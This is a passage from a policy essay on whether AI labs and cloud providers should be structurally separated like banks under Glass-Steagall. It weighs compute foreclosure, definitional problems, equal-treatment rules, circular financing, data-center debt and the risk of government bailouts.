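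In the earlier foreclosure example, the supplier earns a profit of 10 from renting to the lab and could earn up to 30 by winning the lab's customers, so refusing to rent pays only if more than a third of those customers switch to the supplier. A lab with four suppliers can probably keep serving most of its customers when one refuses, so refusal is unlikely to pay. Google's deal with OpenAI fits this reasoning. The deal is stronger evidence if chips were scarce at the time, because Google could then have refused OpenAI and easily rented them to someone else.

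An advocate would answer that OpenAI is not a typical customer. In the incident the FTC study documented, a startup was pushed back in line for chips. Switching clouds is also expensive, partly because cloud companies charge fees for taking data out.

Multi-cloud purchasing seriously weakens the claim that integrated clouds will deny leading labs the computing they need, though smaller labs may still be vulnerable. The objection that separation would lose the gains from integration is plausible but unmeasured. It is strongest for Google, which owns its chips, cloud and models, and weakest where separate companies already cooperate by contract.

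### Who is an AI company?

Regulators can easily check whether a firm has a charter to take insured deposits, so banking law can use the charter to decide which firms to restrict. Firms want the charter because it brings cheap funding and access to the payment system, so they apply for it and accept the restrictions. Being an "AI company" brings no such privilege, and a company facing a breakup would have strong reason to argue that it isn't one.

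Consider a small company that sells scheduling software to dentists over the internet. It adds a feature that uses an AI model to summarize patients' phone calls, and it runs everything in a data center that it owns. The 2025 cloud blueprint and the 2026 proposal for "A Glass-Steagall for AI" treat this company differently:

| What the company does | 2025 blueprint | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
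| Runs its software in its own data center | Allowed | Must give up the data center or the AI feature |
| Also rents spare servers to other firms | Must give up the rentals or the software | Must give up the data center or the AI feature |
| Rents all its computing from a cloud company | Allowed | Allowed |

The 2026 result is hard to defend, since this company has no cloud customers to mistreat and no influence on the AI investment boom. The 2025 result is better, but renting out even a few servers would make the company a cloud provider. It would then have to give up its software even if it removed the AI feature, because the blueprint also separates clouds from software as a service. Ramzanali deliberately sets no minimum size, arguing that small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market and that new entrants should meet the same standards as everyone else.

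Another problem with the blueprint's sample bill is that it would forbid a cloud company, or anyone who owns one, to own a line of business that "utilizes" an AI model. Read literally, this could stop Amazon from owning both AWS and Whole Foods if the grocery chain used AI to forecast demand. The bill makes an exception for AI that a cloud provider uses only to improve its own operations, but it is unclear whether those operations include selling groceries.

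Advocates can fairly reply that banking law has had the same trouble. In 1985, as Zywicki recounts, the retailer Sears bought a bank to support its new Discover credit card. Sears gave up the bank's power to make commercial loans so that it would not legally count as a bank holding company. Regulators once classified cash machines as bank branches. Congress kept amending the law and did not abandon separation. Some proposals for other digital markets also exempt small firms. For example, the AMERICA Act, a 2023 Senate bill, would stop only large platforms from owning more than one part of the digital advertising business.

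The objection is therefore strong against these drafts but not against every possible way of drawing the line. For the competition argument, a law could cover only companies that earn more than a certain amount from renting out computing, and bar them from selling general-purpose models. Deleting the word "utilizes" would fix the Whole Foods problem. The stability argument needs a broader rule that covers private data centers such as Meta's. Those differ from the dental software company's mainly in size, so a rule aimed at overbuilding would need a size threshold.

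### Equal treatment instead of separate owners

A government could require the companies to treat customers equally without splitting them up. Ramzanali's sample bill includes such a rule alongside separation, and he thinks each would work without the other. Cloud companies would have to give "similarly situated" users the same access, prices and quality of service, whether or not the cloud company had a stake in the user. They would also have to publish their prices and policies for allocating scarce supplies. The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could enforce the rule, and injured customers could sue for three times their losses.

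Rules against self-preferencing and discriminatory pricing would address the case of the startup that lost its place in line for chips, and they would let Google's chip designers and model builders keep working together. Zywicki favors such rules for banks instead of a ban on common ownership.

Advocates of separation reply that equal treatment is much harder to police. A lab that wants 50,000 chips for three years and a startup that wants 50 for a month are not obviously "similarly situated", so a cloud company can nearly always find a reason to treat them differently. Even equal prices can put an outside lab at a disadvantage. Suppose a cloud company spends 60 to supply computing and charges everyone 100, including its own model division. An outside lab must charge customers more than 100 to cover its costs. The model division's payment never leaves the company, so the company can charge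 customers 90 and still make a profit. It earns less than it would by renting to the lab, but it may accept that for a while to drive the lab out of business. This works only if the lab can't find cheaper computing elsewhere.

Railroad history supports the advocates here. Congress banned discriminatory railroad practices in 1887 and then separated railroads from coal mining in 1906, which suggests that lawmakers found the earlier rules insufficient. Banking is a more encouraging precedent for rules without separation. Since 1999 a bank and a brokerage can have the same owner, subject to limits on their dealings with each other. But bank examiners work on site and can inspect those dealings, while the sample bill would police cloud companies through investigations and lawsuits, which usually come after the harm.

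The advocates are right that separation can be enforced more reliably than equal-treatment rules. But it also does more harm if joint design is as valuable as the companies believe. Equal-treatment rules are probably enough for large labs with several suppliers, but for startups the rules would need something like bank examiners, with access to the records of who asked for chips, who got them and when.

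## Whether AI labs and cloud providers are too big to fail

People who call an AI company too big to fail may mean that its failure would spread losses through the financial system, that its customers could not replace its services quickly, or that the government would rescue it for strategic reasons. A very large bank usually fits all three descriptions, but an AI company may fit only one. For example, a lab's failure could leave its suppliers unable to repay their lenders, even if its users moved to a rival within days. A cloud provider could be almost impossible to replace but in no danger of bankruptcy.

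### Money that returns to its source

The financial worry starts with circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer who spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker buys shares in a lab for 10, and the lab spends the 10 on chips that cost 3 to make. The chip maker reports a profit of 7 and owns shares that it values at 10. But no outside customer has paid anything, and the chip maker has 3 less in cash than when it started. If the lab later finds enough paying customers, the shares will be worth what the chip maker paid for them. If the lab fails, the chip maker loses a buyer and has to write off the shares, which turns its profit of 7 into a loss of 3.

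The effect on the chip maker's share price can be much larger. If investors expected the same sale every year and valued the company at 20 times its annual profit, those sales accounted for 140 of its market value, all of which could disappear.

Losses inside such a loop fall on shareholders. A lab can't default on its shares, because they carry no right to repayment. In this respect the loop is safer than the loans of the dot-com years, when Lucent, Nortel and Cisco provided over $10 billion for customers to buy their telecom equipment. Ramzanali thinks the loop could still make a crash worse, because if a lab got into trouble, its suppliers would lose orders and their stakes in the lab would fall in value.

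### Debts, leases and guarantees

Borrowing spreads the losses to lenders who never invested in the lab. Suppose a developer borrows 50 to build a data center because the lab has promised to rent it. If the lab fails and nobody else will pay the same rent, the developer can't repay the 50, and its lenders lose money.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that pace, the stated commitments equal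 about 13 years of revenue, though revenue was growing by 47 percent a quarter.

These figures make part of Ramzanali's argument out of date. In March, Ramzanali contrasted trillions of dollars of investment with 2025 revenues of $13 billion at OpenAI and $4 billion at Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue in one quarter has now matched the two labs' combined revenue for all of 2025. Ramzanali also cited an expectation that Anthropic would make no profit before 2029, but it had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The gap between spending and income has narrowed but not closed. J.P. Morgan's analysts estimated that the industry would need $650 billion of revenue a year to justify its building plans, and Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about a tenth of that.

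Much of the borrowing does not appear on the technology companies' books. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl financed a $27 billion data center in Louisiana through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity created to own one project and borrow for it. The vehicle owes the money, and lenders trust it because Meta has committed to pay for what the vehicle builds. Meta's auditor flagged the arrangement but accepted the accounting.

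In November 2026 the Federal Reserve published its first close look at such promises, summarized in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Seven large companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. They had made more than $2 trillion of other promises through take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a customer to pay whether or not it uses the service, and guarantees of the future value of assets such as chips. They also carry roughly $800 billion of ordinary debt. The $3 trillion in promises can't simply be added to this debt, because it counts distant payments at full value and includes guarantees that may never cost anything.

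Part of the money comes from private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. Those funds invest for pension plans and insurers. Life insurers and high-yield bond funds also hold some of the riskier data center debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion in exposure, but that figure includes their dealings with utilities and the strongest technology companies, so most of it is probably safe. The Federal Reserve still considers the banking system sound, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

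Central bankers have nevertheless become more worried. In November 2025, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that AI funding did not mirror the systemic risk that led to the Great Recession (Treasury Today, 2025). A year later, 87 percent of the 23 market contacts that the New York Fed surveyed named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50 percent in the spring. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and judges that stress in one area is now more likely to spread to others.

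The big cloud companies could absorb large losses because their older businesses generate strong cash flows. Labs and neoclouds are more fragile. CoreWeave, a neocloud, had $14 billion of debt in 2025 and $5 billion of revenue. A leading lab's failure could therefore do damage through its broken contracts, but the larger danger is a fall in demand for every lab at once, which rescuing one lab would not reverse.

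### The sell-off of November 2026

Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5 percent between October 6 and November 20, 2026, while the Nasdaq index fell by 17.9 percent and the S&P 500 by 11.6 percent (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Investors doubted that AI spending could last, but they also had reasons to sell Nvidia in particular. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after a scandal, and Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating its accounting. Anthropic had no part in either problem, but its shares still fell by 8.5 percent on November 20, their first full day of trading.

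Nvidia's shares rose 31 percent on November 23 and lost more than 6 percent the next day. Credit markets remained under stress, according to a market blog post, *Nvidia got its bounce. Credit markets aren't buying the whole story* (Mark, 2026). But two days later the Bank of England reported that spillovers between markets had been limited and that the British financial system had been resilient.

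The episode is good evidence that fear spreads quickly among AI companies, but weaker evidence about the rest of the financial system, because Nvidia was still reporting strong earnings and had raised its revenue forecast. A lab that stopped paying for its data centers would be a much harder test of that system than a profitable chip maker that lost half its market value.

### Replacing a cloud, replacing a model

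Customers depend on the large clouds much as they depend on electricity. On October 20, 2025, a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of AWS's databases disrupted services in its Virginia region for most of a day. Users could not reach Snapchat, Venmo, Lloyds Bank and other services. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft's Azure disrupted Alaska Airlines' website and app. In May 2024, Google accidentally deleted the cloud account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and members could not use their online accounts for about a week, even though it had backups with another provider.

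Outages show how much customers depend on a cloud, but a bankrupt cloud company would not necessarily switch off its machines. American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while a court deals with its debts, and the creditors of a busy data center usually want it to stay open. A government might have to lend money for power and staff in the meantime, but it could do that without rescuing the company's shareholders or existing lenders.

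European regulators already treat some cloud providers as critical suppliers to the financial industry. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, they designate technology providers whose failure could disrupt the financial system. They consider how many important institutions rely on a provider, for which functions, and how hard it would be to switch. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors can inspect these providers and fine them for refusing to cooperate. In Britain, the Treasury can designate critical suppliers under a 2023 law, and financial regulators can then require them to test their systems and report incidents. Neither law guarantees a failing provider a rescue or requires large providers to be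 broken up.

For most uses, an AI lab is easier to replace than a cloud provider. An application usually sends text to a model over the internet and receives text back, so a developer can often switch to another lab's model with a small change to the code. The developer must then check that the new model does the job equally well, which may take days for a chatbot and much longer for a system that handles insurance claims. Switching clouds is usually a much bigger job because it involves transferring data and rewriting software.

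Rivals would also need enough chips to serve the failed lab's customers. The owners of the chips that lab had used would be looking for new renters, but switching the chips to another lab's models could take weeks. A cloud outage can also disable AI services, as happened to the AI search company Perplexity in October 2025. The claim that customers could not replace the service is therefore strong for the largest clouds and fairly weak for any single lab. It will become stronger for labs if banks and hospitals build important systems around one model without testing another.

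### Would the government step in?

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a government "backstop" could help finance the company's enormous spending on chips. Such a guarantee could let OpenAI borrow more cheaply, because taxpayers would bear some of the lenders' risk. Friar soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", arguing that the country had at least five major frontier model companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.

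Sacks's argument is convincing if one lab fails alone, but less so if several run out of money at once, or if a failing lab has a model that the military relies on and no rival can match. Governments have rescued companies that held no deposits before. Congress guaranteed loans to the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971, and the Treasury put tens of billions of dollars into General Motors and Chrysler from 2008. Supporters of an AI rescue could make a similar argument by pointing to competition with China.

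Democrats in Congress are trying to rule out a bailout. On October 28, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters proposed a nonbinding resolution against rescuing AI companies or financial institutions that AI investments had made insolvent (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). In a November Wall Street Journal op-ed, "No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail", Senator Adam Schiff called on Congress to make clear that there will be "no taxpayer-funded bailout" (Schiff, 2026). He also plans a Senate resolution, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

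Such promises are hard to believe because a later Congress can break them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the government protected all its depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit, although the bank was not on the official list of systemically important institutions. The one real obstacle to rescuing a lab is that, since 2010, the Federal Reserve has been able to make emergency loans only through programs open to many firms. Saving a single company would therefore probably require Congress or another agency to provide the money.

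Whether the government should own stakes in these companies is also disputed. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised the company. Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies but says any financial relief should bring public benefits, such as public equity stakes. A stake would give taxpayers a share of any recovery. But if the government bought it before a crisis, lenders might take it as a sign that officials would not let the company fail.

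### An expected rescue in place of deposit insurance

An expected rescue can create the same moral hazard as deposit insurance. Suppose a company with equity of 8 and debt of 92 can take the earlier bet, which has even chances of gaining 20 or losing 30. Its lenders are uninsured but believe that if the company fails, the government will repay them in full with probability *p*.

With no chance of a rescue, the lenders would demand an extra 22 if the bet won, as before. If the government would cover their loss with probability *p*, they need only an extra 22 × (1 − *p*). The owners then gain 20 − 22 × (1 − *p*) if the bet wins and lose 8 if it fails, which averages to −5 + 11*p*.

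| Chance of rescue | Extra interest if the bet wins | Owners on average | Taxpayers on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | −5 | 0 |
| 25% | 16.5 | −2.25 | −2.75 |
| 50% | 11 | +0.5 | −5.5 |
| 100% | 0 | +6 | −11 |

The bet becomes profitable for the owners once the chance of rescue exceeds 5/11, or about 45 percent. If a rescue is certain, the results match those of the insured bank. Lenders only need to think a rescue is likely; the government doesn't have to promise one.

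With equity of *E*, up to 30, the owners' average becomes −5 + *p* × (30 − *E*)/2. As with the insured bank, equity of 20 removes the temptation, however likely a rescue is. With equity of 30 or more, the lenders can't lose, so the prospect of a rescue changes nothing. So the danger is greatest for neoclouds and special-purpose vehicles that borrow heavily, and small for a company like Microsoft. Labs fall in between. They have raised much of their money by selling shares, but a supplier that expects a rescue may sign a huge contract with a lab as carelessly as a lender would make a loan.

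The calculation also assumes that the rescue repays lenders. In General Motors' 2009 bankruptcy, the government kept the factories running while the old shareholders lost nearly everything and bondholders took heavy losses. A rescue on those terms protects the business without rewarding careless lending. Lenders to AI companies don't seem to be counting on a full rescue, since credit tightened in November 2026 as confidence in AI fell.

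### What separation would change

Banking history gives little reason to expect that separation would end rescues. In May 1984, large depositors, whose money was mostly uninsured, ran from Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest American bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, and the government took about 80 percent of the bank. The main parts of Glass-Steagall were still law, but they did not prevent the rescue because the bank's losses came from ordinary lending, including oil and gas loans it had bought from a small bank in Oklahoma.

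After 2008, regulators relied mainly on capital and failure planning. The largest banks must have more equity, pass regular stress tests and write "living wills" that explain how the authorities could wind them down. More equity helps even if lenders are certain of a rescue, as the formula above shows, but governments can relax these rules. On the day it warned about AI debt, the Bank of England set out plans to lower banks' capital floors, as Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports.

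Splitting a cloud company from a lab would protect the cloud company from the lab's losses, but the lab would still be betting heavily on its next models. It might also be more likely to fail on its own. Alphabet can use its profits from search to support Google DeepMind through years of losses, whereas an independent lab would have to persuade investors to keep funding it, perhaps during a sell-off.

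Separation would do more to limit circular financing. If the chip maker in the earlier example could not own shares in the lab, the lab would have to raise the 10 elsewhere. If the lab then failed, the chip maker would lose a customer but not an investment. Ramzanali expects that outside investors with diversified portfolios would spread such losses more safely. But "A Glass-Steagall for AI" would still allow ordinary contracts between labs and cloud companies. A lab could therefore promise to rent far more computing than it could afford, and developers could borrow against that promise. To limit this risk, regulators could require more equity in the special-purpose vehicles or make the insurers and funds that lend to them hold more capital.

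If AWS were separated from Amazon, it would have the same data centers and customers, and a hospital that depends on it would find it no easier to leave. Keeping backups with another provider and regularly practicing the switch to them would help that hospital more than a change in who owns AWS.
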